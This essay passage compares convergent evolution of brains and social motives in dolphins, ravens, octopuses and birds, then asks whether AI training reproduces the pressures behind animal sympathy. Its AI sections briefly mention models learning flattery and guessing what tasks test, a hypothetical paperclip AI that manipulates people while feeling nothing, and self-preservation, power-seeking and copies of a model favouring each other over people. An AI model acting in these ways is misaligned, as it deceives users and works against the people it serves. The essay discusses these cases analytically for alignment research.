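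Killing a calf can benefit a male because the calf's mother will be ready to breed again sooner. Male lions and some male monkeys also kill infants, probably for the same reason. Dieter Lukas and Elise Huchard (2014) compared 260 mammal species and found that infanticide by males evolves mainly in social species in which a few males father most of the young. This suggests that social conditions predict the behaviour across mammals, although dolphins do not fit the pattern well because females mate with many males. Infanticide has evolved repeatedly, as cooperation has, and an animal with strong social motives may still be dangerous to calves other than its own.

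### Ravens and octopuses

Ravens form lasting partnerships without any of this mammalian inheritance. Bugnyar (2023), in *Why are ravens smart?*, describes breeding pairs that stay together for years and defend a territory. Younger birds gather to feed in groups whose members come and go. In the Austrian Alps, each marked raven fought or exchanged threats with about 8 to 12 other marked birds in a year, but preened or sat close to only one or two.

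Ravens join about 5–10% of conflicts between other ravens, and they choose sides. A raven may defend a partner with whom it trades support, while young males often join an attack on a bird that ranks above them. Ravens also interfere when other birds are forming bonds. As with dolphins, their alliances serve both affection and ambition, and observers can't always tell which one is motivating a bird.

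The best evidence of sympathy comes from a study by Orlaith Fraser and Bugnyar (2010), who watched what happened after 152 conflicts among 13 captive ravens. Bystanders often sat with the loser or preened it, and were more likely to do so when they had a close relationship with the loser and when the fight was more intense. This looks like consolation, but a raven might comfort its partner because the partner's distress upsets it or because it has learned to look after a useful ally. This behaviour would be harder to study in the wild, where Bugnyar's team can identify only the birds they have caught and marked.

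Octopuses are very different. Most live alone, and many species eat their own kind. A female may kill and eat a male after mating, and males of some species reduce the risk by keeping their distance and reaching out with one arm to mate. A mother guards her eggs, often without eating, but she usually dies around the time they hatch, so she doesn't raise her young.

Some octopuses do live close together. Gloomy octopuses do so at two sites in Jervis Bay, Australia, where shells or rocks provide dens on an otherwise bare seabed. They fight, mate and signal to rivals by turning dark. Peter Godfrey-Smith and colleagues (2022) recorded octopuses there throwing shells, silt or algae 102 times. Seventeen of the throws hit another octopus, and some of these hits appeared deliberate. Nobody has reported lasting friendships among these octopuses, and they may put up with neighbours only because dens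 are scarce.

The larger Pacific striped octopus comes closer to a bond. In captivity, pairs have shared a den for several days and mated beak to beak, and the females can produce eggs repeatedly instead of dying after one brood. Day octopuses in the Red Sea hunt alongside several species of fish. Eduardo Sampaio and colleagues (2024) analysed 13 of these hunts and found that goatfish explored and influenced where the group went, while the octopus largely decided whether and when the group moved. Octopuses also punched fish, especially groupers that waited for food without helping to find it. The octopus and fish coordinate, but both get food by doing so, and this requires no concern for the other animal.

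| Animal | Care of young after birth or hatching | Social ties | Harm to their own kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottlenose dolphins | Mothers nurse for years | Male alliances that can last for decades | Coercion of females, infanticide |
| Ravens | Both parents feed the young | Pair bonds, a few close companions | Fights over food and rank |
| Most octopuses | None | Brief or none known | Cannibalism |

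### Do social motives come from intelligence?

Dolphins, ravens and octopuses fit the hypothesis that social motives arise from parental care and group life rather than from intelligence alone. Dolphins and ravens raise their young, interact with the same companions for years, and form attachments. Octopuses solve problems well, but they do not raise their young or live in lasting groups, and they mostly do not form attachments.

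We can also test the hypothesis on animals not known for their intelligence. Prairie voles are small rodents that form pair bonds and raise their young together. James Burkett and colleagues (2016) found that they groom a familiar vole for longer if it has just had a stressful experience. Meadow voles, which are close relatives but do not usually form pair bonds, did not do this. This is good evidence that consolation does not require great intelligence, and that it can differ between similar animals with different social lives.

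Intelligence and social life are hard to separate in cetaceans because they may have evolved together. *The Social Cetaceans*, published in Inference, describes a correlation between group size and relative brain size that Marino reported in 1996 for 16 species of toothed whale, but calls the link speculative. Bugnyar similarly thinks that living in changing groups may have helped make ravens clever. If group life produces both intelligence and attachment, the two will often occur together even if neither causes the other.

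The comparison across large groups has few independent cases. Dolphins, apes and elephants all inherited maternal care from early mammals, so they count as one case for this purpose. Birds are probably a second and cephalopods a third. If each of the three had an even chance of forming attachments, whatever its family life, all three would still match the hypothesis one time in eight, so the pattern could easily be luck.

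Cephalopods also live shorter lives than the other two, which leaves little time for a partnership to benefit the partners. A long life would therefore predict attachment in these three cases as well as parental care does. Comparing close relatives, as in the vole study, is a better way to separate such explanations, and researchers could compare striped octopuses with their solitary relatives.

Still, octopuses show that intelligence doesn't always bring social motives, so we can't infer from an AI's intelligence alone that it would have sympathy.

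## Brain anatomy, recordings from neurons, and genes

Two animals can do the same thing with very different brains. Anatomy can show whether their brains are organised alike, and studies of genes and embryos can help determine whether they inherited that organisation from a common ancestor.

### The bird forebrain

The neocortex, a sheet of neurons that usually has six layers, covers most of a mammal's forebrain and is the largest part of the mammalian pallium, the upper forebrain. Birds also have a large pallium, but its neurons sit in clusters without obvious layers. About a century ago, anatomists thought most of the bird forebrain was an enlarged striatum, a deeper structure. Because birds had no cortex, anatomists also assumed birds could not think in complex ways, as Güntürkün and Bugnyar (2016) recount in *Cognition without Cortex*.

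Experiments with corvids and parrots refuted that assumption, and the anatomical description was also wrong. From the 1960s, Harvey Karten showed that the clusters have connections much like those of the cortex. In 2002 a group of neuroscientists agreed that most of the bird forebrain is pallium. The pallium is homologous in birds and mammals, meaning that both inherited it from a common ancestor, although it looks very different in the two groups.

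The striatum, which helps animals learn which actions bring rewards, is very similar in birds and mammals. Its basic circuits probably go back to a vertebrate that lived about 535 million years ago. Crows and apes may therefore have inherited some of the similarities in their motives, even if they evolved similar problem-solving abilities independently.

Corvid and parrot brains weigh 5 to 20 grams, compared with 275 to 500 grams for ape brains. Güntürkün and Bugnyar conclude that complex cognition requires neither a layered cortex nor a heavy brain. The number of neurons may matter more than the weight. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues reported that parrot and songbird brains contain on average about twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same mass. A raven still has far fewer neurons than a chimpanzee.

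The bird pallium also resembles the cortex in how its neurons are arranged and connected. In the areas that process sight and sound, neurons form three layer-like bands with columns of connections running across them. Regions of the pigeon forebrain, like those of the mammalian forebrain, form modules linked by a few highly connected hubs. Güntürkün and Bugnyar infer that there are "only limited degrees of freedom" in building a brain for complex cognition.

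This conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Many networks have modules and hubs, including the nervous system of a roundworm, so this likeness is weak evidence about thinking in particular. Güntürkün and Bugnyar also accept that birds and mammals may have inherited a few of the same genes and cell types, which made them likely to evolve in similar ways. That would make the case closer to parallel evolution than to full convergence.

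### Did birds and mammals inherit the same sensory circuit?

Sensory information takes a similar route through the pallium in birds, reptiles and mammals. Receiver neurons get signals from the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and pass them to integrator neurons. The integrator neurons then signal to output neurons, whose fibres leave the pallium. Biologists have long disagreed whether the three groups inherited this circuit or evolved it separately. Three papers published in *Science* in February 2025 addressed the question.

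Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, examined how the circuit develops. They injected chick and gecko embryos with a chemical that labels cells formed at the time of the injection, then compared the order in which neurons formed with the known order in mice. In the mouse cortex, output neurons form before receivers, and integrators form last. In the chick's largest sensory area, receivers form first. In the hyperpallium, another sensory area, when a neuron forms does not predict its role. In geckos, the order resembles the mouse's in the upper circuit and the chick's in the lower circuit, but this result is tentative because the team had only two or three gecko embryos for each stage.

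The chick's largest sensory area also grows from a different part of the embryonic pallium than the neocortex does. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), team member Marco Grillo compared the bird and mammal circuits to the wings of birds and bats, because the circuits work alike but develop in radically different ways.

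The team then compared gene activity in about 3,100 chick neurons and 3,600 mouse neurons that had formed early in development. Inhibitory neurons, which dampen the activity of other neurons, were similar in the two species, but excitatory neurons, which pass signals along the circuit, mostly differed. When a computer sorted all the cells into groups by gene activity, four of the six excitatory groups came almost entirely from one species, while all four inhibitory groups contained cells from both species.

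*Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (2024), a preprint of another of the three papers, reports much the same split in adult animals. Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues measured gene activity in 91,829 cells from the chicken pallium and compared them with cells from mice and lizards. Nearly all the chicken's inhibitory cell types had clear counterparts in the mouse, though in different proportions. One family of inhibitory neurons that is common in the mammalian pallium made up only about 6% of the inhibitory neurons in the chicken's. Excitatory neurons matched well in the hippocampus but had diverged in most other areas.

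One exception was the mesopallium, a part of the bird pallium whose excitatory neurons resemble those in the deep layers of mammalian cortex. Zaremba and colleagues called this resemblance a homology in their preprint, but in the version published in *Science* they wrote only that the gene activity is "akin to" that of the mammalian cells.

In chickens, the hyperpallium at the top of the pallium and the nidopallium lower down develop separately, and shortly before hatching they still contain mostly different cell types. But in adults, many neurons in the two regions have almost the same gene activity. Cells with different origins can therefore become alike even within one brain, so similar gene activity does not prove common ancestry.

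The third paper, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* (Hecker, Kempynck et al., 2025), studied enhancers, stretches of DNA that control when and where genes are active. Hecker and colleagues trained neural networks to recognise the enhancer patterns typical of each cell type, then used the networks to compare species. They again found that inhibitory neurons were very similar across species. Excitatory neurons matched to varying degrees, with those in the mesopallium most like those in the deep layers of the cortex.

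The findings are compatible because they concern different levels of organisation.

| Level | Comparison of birds and mammals | Most likely history |
|---|---|---|
| Pallium as a whole | Same region, different layout | Inherited, then reorganised |
| Inhibitory neurons | Most types match | Inherited |
| Excitatory neurons in the hippocampus | Types match | Inherited |
| Excitatory neurons elsewhere | Few close matches | Diverged |
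| Sensory circuit | Same three roles in the same order | Probably convergent |

Birds and mammals inherited many of the same components but probably assembled this circuit separately, using excitatory neurons that had become different. The circuit itself is convergent, but the shared components may have made that convergence more likely.

Rueda-Alaña and colleagues assume that if two animals inherited a circuit, their embryos should still build it in a similar way. This is usually true, but there are exceptions. Sharks and lampreys, for example, both inherited a gut from the ancestor of all vertebrates but form it from different parts of the embryo. *A common developmental plan for neocortical gene-expressing neurons in the pallium* (2014) argues that the common ancestor of birds, turtles and mammals already had the neuron types found in different cortical layers and that its descendants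 rearranged them. The evidence in the 2025 papers makes this less likely, because the excitatory neurons differ in gene activity as well as in when and where they form. But inherited neurons could also have come to differ in these ways over about 320 million years of separate evolution. Researchers also disagree about how many divisions the pallium has and which ones correspond between species, which makes it harder to establish that two circuits come from different regions.

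None of the three papers examined crows or parrots. Chickens and geckos have the circuit too, so its convergence is evidence about how vertebrates process sensory information, not specifically about what makes a few of them unusually intelligent.

### Recordings from crows

Planning and self-control in mammals depend on the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. In birds, an area at the back of the forebrain, the nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL), has similar functions. It combines information from several senses, connects to areas that control movement and receives a dense supply of dopamine. Damage to either area impairs performance on the same kinds of task. Güntürkün and Bugnyar think the two areas probably evolved independently, because they lie at opposite ends of the forebrain and differ in some of their gene activity.

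Single neurons in these areas also behave similarly in birds and monkeys. When either animal has to remember something for a few seconds, some neurons keep firing until it responds. Others respond to the rule the animal is following or to the number of items it sees. These similarities are better evidence of convergence in organisation than test scores are, but some of them are unsurprising, because an animal can do a memory task only if something in its brain preserves the information during the delay. That doesn't require sustained firing, however, since a computer can store a number without any continuing activity.

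Andreas Nieder, Lysann Wagener and Paul Rinnert (2020) used recordings from the NCL to look for a sign of conscious perception. They trained two carrion crows to report whether they had seen a light, which was sometimes absent and sometimes so faint that the birds missed it. After a delay, the colour of a signal showed whether the crow should report having seen the light by moving its head or by keeping still. The crow could not plan its movement before the signal appeared, so the neurons' activity during the delay was unlikely to reflect such a plan.

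Crows sometimes reported seeing a faint light and sometimes denied seeing one of the same brightness. Early in a trial, activity in the crows' neurons mostly followed the light's brightness. Later in the trial, it predicted what the crow would report. Researchers have found similar activity in primates and often treat it as a marker of conscious perception.

The experiment shows that crows have an internal signal that follows their judgement about a light and not just its brightness, and that such a signal does not require a layered cortex. This does not establish that seeing the light feels like anything to a crow, because the late activity might be a stored yes-or-no decision, which a simple machine could also have. The same activity in a human brain is stronger evidence of experience because people can describe what they saw, but even then it could be a consequence of conscious perception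 and not its basis. The researchers also did not alter the activity to see whether the crows' reports changed.

The result is also not clear evidence that consciousness evolved convergently. Nieder and colleagues left open whether its neural basis evolved separately in birds or was already present before mammals appeared. Similar experiments on reptiles would help distinguish these possibilities, but negative results would be hard to interpret because a lineage can lose an ability.

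### The octopus nervous system

An octopus has about 500 million neurons, and roughly two-thirds of them are in its arms. In 2001 Germán Sumbre and colleagues severed the connections between an octopus's brain and one of its arms. When they stimulated the arm, it still extended almost normally, so the arm must contain much of the control system for this movement.

An octopus's brain can guide its arms, so popular accounts go too far when they conclude that each arm has a mind of its own. Tamar Gutnick and colleagues (2011) gave octopuses a transparent maze that they could enter with only one arm at a time. The arm had to leave the water on the way, so it could not find the food by taste. Most of the octopuses learned to guide the arm to food they could see. Their brains must have used vision to direct it, even if the arm handled many of the details. No bird or mammal divides control between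 brain and limbs to this degree, so octopuses are strong evidence that flexible problem-solving can occur in a nervous system organised very differently from theirs.

The octopus brain also has features familiar from vertebrates. Its vertical lobe contains about 25 million neurons and is important for learning. When Tal Shomrat and colleagues (2008) interfered with the lobe, octopuses could still learn to avoid an object but remembered the lesson poorly the next day. Octopuses and mammals both store memories by strengthening heavily used connections between neurons, but they do so with partly different molecules. In the mammalian hippocampus, this strengthening usually depends on a protein called the NMDA receptor, but in the vertical lobe it does not.

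Octopuses and vertebrates also appear to have separately expanded some of the same kinds of genes. MicroRNAs are short molecules that reduce how much protein a cell makes from particular genes. Grygoriy Zolotarov and colleagues (2022) identified 42 new microRNA families in octopuses, most of them active mainly in nervous tissue. The only comparable expansions they knew of had occurred in vertebrates. Caroline Albertin and colleagues (2015) had already found that octopuses have 168 genes for protocadherins, proteins that help neurons make the right connections. That was far more than other invertebrates were known to have, and vertebrates had separately expanded the same family.

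Complex brains may need more ways to control genes and tell neurons apart, but the evidence is a correlation across two lineages, octopuses and vertebrates. Many vertebrates with the extra microRNA and protocadherin genes are not especially intelligent. The extra genes may be necessary for a complex brain but not sufficient, or they may have accompanied some other change. Both lineages inherited microRNAs and protocadherins from their common ancestor and then expanded them independently.

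### Whale and dolphin brains

Whales and dolphins inherited their neocortex from an ancestor they share with apes, but its structure has since changed. It is thin and heavily folded, and most of it lacks a clear fourth layer, where signals from the thalamus mainly arrive in other mammals. In whales and dolphins, these signals probably enter through other layers. Dolphins and apes have some similar abilities even though their cortices are less alike than their shared ancestry would suggest.

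Neuron numbers alone do not explain intelligence. Heidi Mortensen and colleagues (2014) estimated that long-finned pilot whales have about 37 billion neurons in the neocortex, compared with about 20 billion in humans. Nobody has shown that pilot whales solve problems better than people, but there is no fair way to test them.

The apparent link between von Economo neurons and intelligence or social life in mammals depended partly on which brains researchers had examined. These large, spindle-shaped cells were already known in humans and great apes when Patrick Hof and Estel Van der Gucht reported them in humpback whales in 2007. Others found them in elephants, and researchers thought the cells might explain why intelligence had converged in mammals. Then Mary Ann Raghanti and colleagues (2015) found them in cows, sheep and horses. Choosing clever animals for behavioural tests creates a similar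 sampling problem.

### What complex brains have in common

The neuroscientist Gerhard Roth compared intelligent species across the animal kingdom in *Convergent evolution of complex brains and high intelligence* (2015). He concluded that high intelligence always depends on a brain centre that combines information from several senses in a large, highly ordered network. This centre is the pallium in birds, the cortex in primates, the vertical lobe in octopuses and the mushroom bodies in insects. He also thought that intelligence increases with how many neurons there are, how densely they are packed and how fast they exchange signals.

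The common features Roth describes are broad, and an engineer might expect something close to them in any system that learns from several kinds of input. This makes it more plausible that they reflect the demands of the task, but it also means they put few limits on what a mind is like, since a crow and a bee could both fit his description.

The biologist Sheryl Coombs and the philosopher Michael Trestman looked for what had made such brains possible. For *A multi trait embodied framework for the evolution of brains and cognition*, they recorded the presence or absence of 35 traits in 17 animal lineages. They started from the premise that only vertebrates, cephalopods and arthropods (the group that includes insects, spiders and crustaceans) have complex brains and cognition. Six traits of the body, senses and brain set these three apart:

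- flexible limbs
- eyes that form detailed images
- eyes that can move
- layered brain areas for vision
- fast movement
- a sense of rotation in three dimensions

Coombs and Trestman think these traits belong together because they all support active sensing, in which an animal moves to get information. A swimming fish, for instance, can judge its speed from how the scene flows past its eyes. Detailed images require far more processing than a simple sense of light and dark, and layered brain areas can do this processing by repeating the same small circuit across the field of view. In one such circuit, first discovered in horseshoe crabs, neighbouring cells inhibit each other, which makes edges stand out. On this theory, the ability to see objects and act on them precisely gave animals a foundation for more complex learning and planning.

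The pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence. If three of the 17 lineages had acquired a trait at random, the chance that they would be exactly these three is 1 in 680. But the six traits are related, since a layered visual area would be of little use without a detailed image to process. It is therefore safer to count three lineages that each acquired a set of traits than to treat each trait as independent evidence. Some segmented worms have only part of the set, which suggests that lineages can acquire it gradually or lose some of it later.

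Other researchers criticised the theory in published commentaries, and Coombs and Trestman (2025) replied in *Multi-trait convergent trends in the evolution of brains and cognition* that November. Some critics thought the premise favoured animals that seem clever to humans. Coombs and Trestman admitted that they should have defined complexity, and proposed a definition based on how many parts work together and how they interact. This avoids using humans as the standard, but complexity in this sense need not be the same as intelligence.

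Several critics questioned the emphasis on vision, since echolocation may be just as demanding. Coombs and Trestman answered that they had included other senses and the brain areas that combine them, but found these in many simpler animals too. Combining the senses, which Roth emphasised, therefore cannot by itself explain why only three lineages developed the most complex brains. Coombs and Trestman added that detailed vision appeared more than 500 million years ago, long before bats and dolphins evolved echolocation in brains already adapted for sight.

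Wright and Clayton raised the more serious objection that it is still unclear how control of the senses and movement leads to complex cognition. The three lineages might have acquired both because they were active hunters, or because some other change favoured both. Coombs and Trestman offer a plausible mechanism, in which circuits that predict what an animal will see next made it easier for more general prediction to evolve, but comparing living animals cannot show that this happened. Bjorn Merker also doubted that there was enough evidence of advanced learning in all three lineages. Coombs and Trestman conceded that their categories of learning were too broad and that researchers have hardly tested many of the simpler animals.

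A mind may not need these traits to work, even if the theory is right about how complex brains evolved. People blind from birth reason and plan as well as anyone else, although they inherited brains from ancestors that could see.

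## Whether AI training supplies the pressures that shaped animals

Crows, octopuses and apes have very different brains, but natural selection produced all of them. The best-known reply to the argument from convergence is that AI systems, because they come from training instead, do not face the selection pressures that made animals alike.

Andrej Karpathy gives the strongest version of the reply in his 2025 essay *The space of minds*. He describes animal intelligence as a single point, or a little cloud, in a large space, because one kind of optimisation produced all of it. Animals must keep their bodies alive in a dangerous world. Natural selection gave them drives for power, status and reproduction, and quick responses such as fear and disgust. Karpathy thinks they also devote a lot of brainpower to understanding others, forming alliances and telling friends from enemies. Curiosity and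 play help them learn about their surroundings.

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, face different pressures from animals. Most of their training consists of predicting text that people wrote, so they learn to imitate any kind of writing in their data. Developers then reward them for solving problems, which encourages them to guess what a task is testing. Companies also test different versions on users and favour those that bring the most people back each day, which encourages flattery. Karpathy calls this "commercial evolution".

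Among other differences, he mentions that brains and computers run on different hardware, and that a model starts each session from fixed weights (the numbers it learned in training) while an animal keeps learning. But he thinks the pressures matter most, because they determine what these systems will become as they improve.

Karpathy's essay contrasts animals with LLMs but reports no experiments, and it overstates some of the differences. He writes that animals need more general abilities than LLMs because failing at any task means death. Yet ravens did badly on spatial tests, and New Caledonian crows lost track of food in a hand, so animal abilities are uneven too. Most octopuses live alone, so an intense social life can't have been a pressure on every intelligent animal.

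Comparing AI training to evolution also mixes two timescales. Natural selection works over generations, but each animal also learns during its life from prediction errors and rewards. LLM training resembles this lifetime learning as much as it resembles evolution. If animals acquire some trait mainly by learning, an AI might acquire it too, even without the selection pressures that shaped animals. This possibility is central to the dispute about sympathy below.

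Karpathy's reply is compatible with everything biologists have found about convergence in animals. Someone can accept that birds and mammals separately evolved similar brain circuits, conclude that intelligent aliens would probably be more like us than previously thought, and still doubt that this applies to AI. Bostrom took much the same view when he contrasted evolved aliens with AI.

### What a convergence depends on

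To tell whether a convergence in animals extends to AI, we have to know what it depends on. *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment* (Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar, 2023) describes convergence in terms of attractors, basins and selection pressures. An attractor is the form that different lineages converge on, a basin is the set of starting conditions from which they reach it, and selection pressures push them towards it.

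In their main example, the attractor is the body shape that sharks and dolphins share, although their ancestors looked very different. The pressure comes from hydrodynamics and the need to swim fast without wasting energy. The basin includes only vertebrates that hunt fish in a certain way. Squid, which have no backbone, hunt in the same water but have a different shape. Kulveit and Hadshar conclude that every convergence depends on certain conditions, and that within its basin other outcomes are unlikely.

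Many groups of vascular plants, which have special tissue for carrying water, have independently evolved into trees. But vascular plants themselves seem to have evolved only once, more than 400 million years ago. Trees may therefore be very likely to evolve once there are vascular plants and unlikely otherwise, a condition that is easy to overlook because trees have evolved so many times. The condition also changes with the definition. Tree ferns count if a tree is any tall, long-lived plant with a trunk. Requiring the trunk to thicken by adding rings of wood excludes them, and trees then depend on a smaller group, the seed plants. Similarly, intelligence may require much less if it means flexible problem-solving than if it must also come with lasting attachments.

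Kulveit and Hadshar compare AI researchers to scientists from another universe who have digital models of Earth's animals but know nothing of its physics. They could work out something about how water behaves by noticing that sharks and dolphins look alike. We know little about the laws that govern intelligence, and convergent minds might help us discover them. Kulveit and Hadshar recommend looking for the same pattern in very different systems, including cultures, economies and technology, because a pattern that holds in all of them is more likely to hold for AI.

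One of their candidates is specialisation. Multicellular organisms evolved independently at least 11 times, and human economies also divide up work. They suggest that specialisation happens when it is hard to make one individual more capable and easy to coordinate several. AI could fit the first condition badly, since developers can make a model larger, which they can't do with a human worker. It could fit the second well, since copies of a model can exchange messages quickly.

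Intelligence may have evolved through a social arms race. An animal gains less and less from understanding a fixed environment better, but its rivals may keep getting cleverer, so there is always more to gain from understanding them. Kulveit and Hadshar present this as one hypothesis among several, and it doesn't easily explain why octopuses, which are solitary, are intelligent.

Kulveit and Hadshar also question whether intelligent systems converge on pursuing goals consistently, as many arguments about AI risk assume. Many animals pursue goals, but predicting what an animal will do usually requires knowing its habits and instincts too. They tentatively guess that pursuing goals consistently takes a lot of information processing and is often not worth it. If so, self-preservation and power-seeking may be less universal among intelligent systems than Bostrom's instrumental reasons suggest.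 This is only modestly reassuring, because an AI may have far more computing power to spare than an animal limited by the food it can catch.

Every intelligent animal evolved, has a body and thinks with neurons. Comparing animals can therefore show that a trait does not depend on a layered cortex or a long life, but no amount of animal research can show whether it depends on having evolved. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Kulveit and Hadshar's post, suggested studying when corporations, governments and armies become more or less like agents. These would be useful cases because they have no single body or brain, although they consist of people.

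### The pressures one by one

The reply consists of claims about separate pressures, and AI training supplies some of these pressures. The table lists six pressures and what we should expect from AI in each case if the reply is right.

| Pressure | Animal trait it may explain | Does AI training supply it? | What the reply predicts for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the same physical world | Keeping track of objects, places and causes | Yes for systems that learn from video or robots, indirectly for text | Similar basic concepts |
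| Limited computation | Simplified representations, habits | Yes, but the limits differ | Similar kinds of shortcut, different details |
| Exploring versus exploiting | Curiosity, play | Hardly at all in text prediction, partly in reward training | Exploration only where it has earned reward |
| Dealing with other agents | Understanding others, alliances, deception | Partly, through human text, users and other AI systems | Skill with people, without loyalty to them |
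| Bodily survival | Hunger, fear, pain | No | Self-protection only as a means to something else |
| Kinship and parental care | Attachment to young and relatives | No | No attachment of this kind |

**The physical world and limited computation** are the best candidates for pressures that affect every mind. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2026 LessWrong post, explains why they work together. An exact description of every atom in an apple would need about 10^25 numbers. No animal or computer can store that many, but a handful, such as the apple's position and momentum, is often enough to predict how it will move. A learner that has to save memory will therefore tend to divide the world into objects. Arithmetic saves memory in the same way, since someone who knows that 3 + 2 = 5 does not have to learn it separately for sheep and for coins.

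*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* distinguishes several levels of shared environment. Every mind in this universe encounters lasting objects and causes, but only some live at a scale of metres, seconds and kilograms, where solids, liquids and containers are useful categories. Vision and sonar may favour different concepts, and concepts such as money and promises might require contact with humans. Convergence should therefore be widest for the most basic concepts, and other concepts could stop converging if the data or the training method changed. This prediction is about representations, so an AI and a crow could both represent an apple as an object without either wanting it.

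**Exploring versus exploiting.** An animal often has to choose between a food source it knows and one it doesn't. Suppose a known bush yields 6 berries per visit, while a new one is equally likely to yield either 0 every time or 10 every time. For a single visit, the known bush is better, because the new one yields 5 on average. Over ten visits, the known bush yields 60 in total. An animal that tries the new bush first, and goes back to the known one if it finds nothing, gets either 100 or 54, which is 77 on average. Curiosity is therefore useful if the animal has enough time left to use what it finds.

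An LLM can't choose what to explore while it learns to predict text, because its developers decide what it reads. Reward training supplies some pressure to explore, since a model that never tries a new approach cannot discover a better one. But what is worth exploring depends on the tasks that developers set, whereas a young crow picks up all sorts of objects, some of which turn out to be useful years later.

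**Other agents.** Text prediction rewards a model for understanding people, because what a character says next depends on what that character knows and wants. During this training, the model has no rivals and no partners who return favours. A raven, by contrast, deals with the same partner for years and may suffer if it misjudges an ally. Users' ratings come closer to a social pressure, but they reward pleasing strangers more than maintaining relationships. Developers could supply more of this pressure by training AI systems together over long periods, so the difference reflects current practice and need not be permanent.

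**Bodily survival.** When a model gives a wrong answer, training changes its weights and the changed model continues, so it doesn't face an animal's risk of starving. If Coombs and Trestman are right that complex brains evolved from the control of moving bodies, most LLMs lack that history too, though a robot's training can include part of it. Developers do discard whole versions of a model, which resembles death, but they keep the versions people want, so this need not favour efforts to stay alive.

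**Kinship.** Biologists explain much of the care that animals give their relatives by Hamilton's rule, under which a gene for helping spreads if

*r × b > c*

Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, *b* is the number the relative gains, and *r* is how closely they are related. For full siblings *r* is ½, so selection favours helping only if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. Nothing in ordinary AI training works like this, because models do not leave offspring according to how well they treat their relatives. If selection of that kind began, identical copies of a model would have an *r* of 1, and selection could favour copies that made large sacrifices for each other, but it would not favour sacrifices for people.

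The reply is therefore strongest on survival and kinship, which mostly concern motives, and weakest on the physical world and limited computation, which mostly concern capacities and organisation.

### The dispute about sympathy

Sympathy is the hardest case to place in the table. It may require kin and allies, which AI training does not supply. But if it is a by-product of how brains learn, an AI that learned in the same way might acquire it without them.

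Yudkowsky (2009), in *Sympathetic Minds*, argued that human sympathy is a particular product of evolution. He distinguished it from empathy, which he defined as predicting other people by making one's own brain behave like theirs. A brain is too complicated to work out from scratch, but people can use their own as a model because it is similar. Sympathy also involves being hurt when someone else is hurt.

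Yudkowsky suggests that sympathy began with love for children and siblings. In the environment where humans evolved, what relatives wanted usually had something to do with their reproductive success, so an urge to share their feelings led people to help them in many situations. Evolution works through small available changes, and brains that already mirrored other people needed only a small change to feel with them. That is why people evolved sympathy rather than an abstract desire for relatives to get what they want, which was also possible in principle. The same urge then helped people keep allies. Vampire bats share blood with bats that have fed them, but a person who shares friends' feelings will find many more ways to earn their favour.

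An AI could model people without sympathizing with them. It could run a separate model of a person, even with a different algorithm from its own, and keep the results apart from its goals. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that wanted only to make paperclips but still needed human cooperation. It would treat people as complicated machines with buttons, and might smile if that got them to cooperate. He thought a significant fraction of evolved aliens might also have sympathy, since something that happened once could happen again.

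Beren Millidge (2023) argued in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* that the basic form of sympathy, which he calls empathy, needs no special evolution. His argument has three steps:

1. A brain builds a detailed model of the world but receives only simple signals of reward and pain. Since it can't experience every situation, it has to learn to estimate how good or bad a new one would be.
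2. An efficient model of the world uses many of the same representations for "I am in pain" and "she is in pain". Storing every concept twice, once for oneself and once for others, would waste memory and require more data.
3. The learned estimate therefore carries over from one's own pain to other people's, and the learner finds their pain bad, even if its original rewards were entirely selfish.

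Millidge predicts from this that empathy should be stronger for those who resemble us, and people do tend to feel more for members of their own group and for species more closely related to humans. He also predicts that empathy should be common among mammals and birds, since he thinks they share this way of learning. He cites experiments in which rats became more sensitive to pain after seeing another rat get electric shocks, and others in which rats would not pull a lever for food if doing so shocked another rat.

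If Millidge is right, AI systems that learn to estimate rewards might come to care about people to some degree. He thinks human text could help by making an AI represent people more as it represents itself. The AI's lack of a human body could have the opposite effect. Yudkowsky's paperclip maker is consistent with this view, because Millidge accepts that an AI that could look up the value of every situation, rather than estimate it, would understand people perfectly and feel nothing for them. He and Yudkowsky disagree partly because they have different kinds of AI in mind.

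Steven Byrnes replied in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) by comparing tofu with feta. Both are white foods that people can pick up with a fork, so their representations in the brain must overlap. Yet adults who like tofu do not therefore like feta, because they have tasted both and learned the difference. "I am eating tofu" and "Ahmed is eating tofu" also overlap, but I get the reward of eating only in the first case. If my brain predicts that reward when I watch Ahmed eat, as it may, it will learn from the error. Byrnes accepts that some feeling might carry over at first. A child who has never seen feta may expect to like it, and a baby who likes hugs may briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one. But he thinks ordinary learning soon corrects this.

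The rule from Lind's simulation shows how this would happen. Suppose an animal gives being in pain a value of −10, and at first gives the same value to seeing another animal in pain. Each time it sees another's pain and feels none itself, the second value moves a tenth of the way towards zero. After 20 times, it is about −1.2. These numbers are invented, and a slower learner would take longer, but the value would still approach zero unless something prevented the correction.

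The correction would be incomplete if another animal's pain often came before one's own, as it might when a predator attacks a group. A reader commenting on Byrnes's post proposed something similar for very social animals, whose young depend on others for food and so do better when those others are well. Byrnes doubted that the effect would last, because people drop many childhood habits when their circumstances change. He gave the example that he started driving as soon as he was old enough, although driving had been forbidden and dangerous throughout his childhood.

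Millidge and Byrnes agree more than their titles suggest. When Byrnes raised the problem in the comments on Millidge's post, using chocolate as the example, Millidge agreed that people often do lose empathy with experience, but thought the brain must have some mechanism that rewards empathy where it lasts. Byrnes also believes in such a mechanism, and thinks it may use the overlap between representations of oneself and others. Both therefore need something besides general learning to explain lasting sympathy in adults.

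James Burkett's vole study supports Byrnes here, because only the species that forms pair bonds consoled its companions, although both species have the same general kind of mammalian brain. Millidge can answer that evolution suppressed empathy in the other species, meadow voles, which is a possibility he allows for. But then we can't use his theory to predict which animals will help each other, and their social life is a better predictor.

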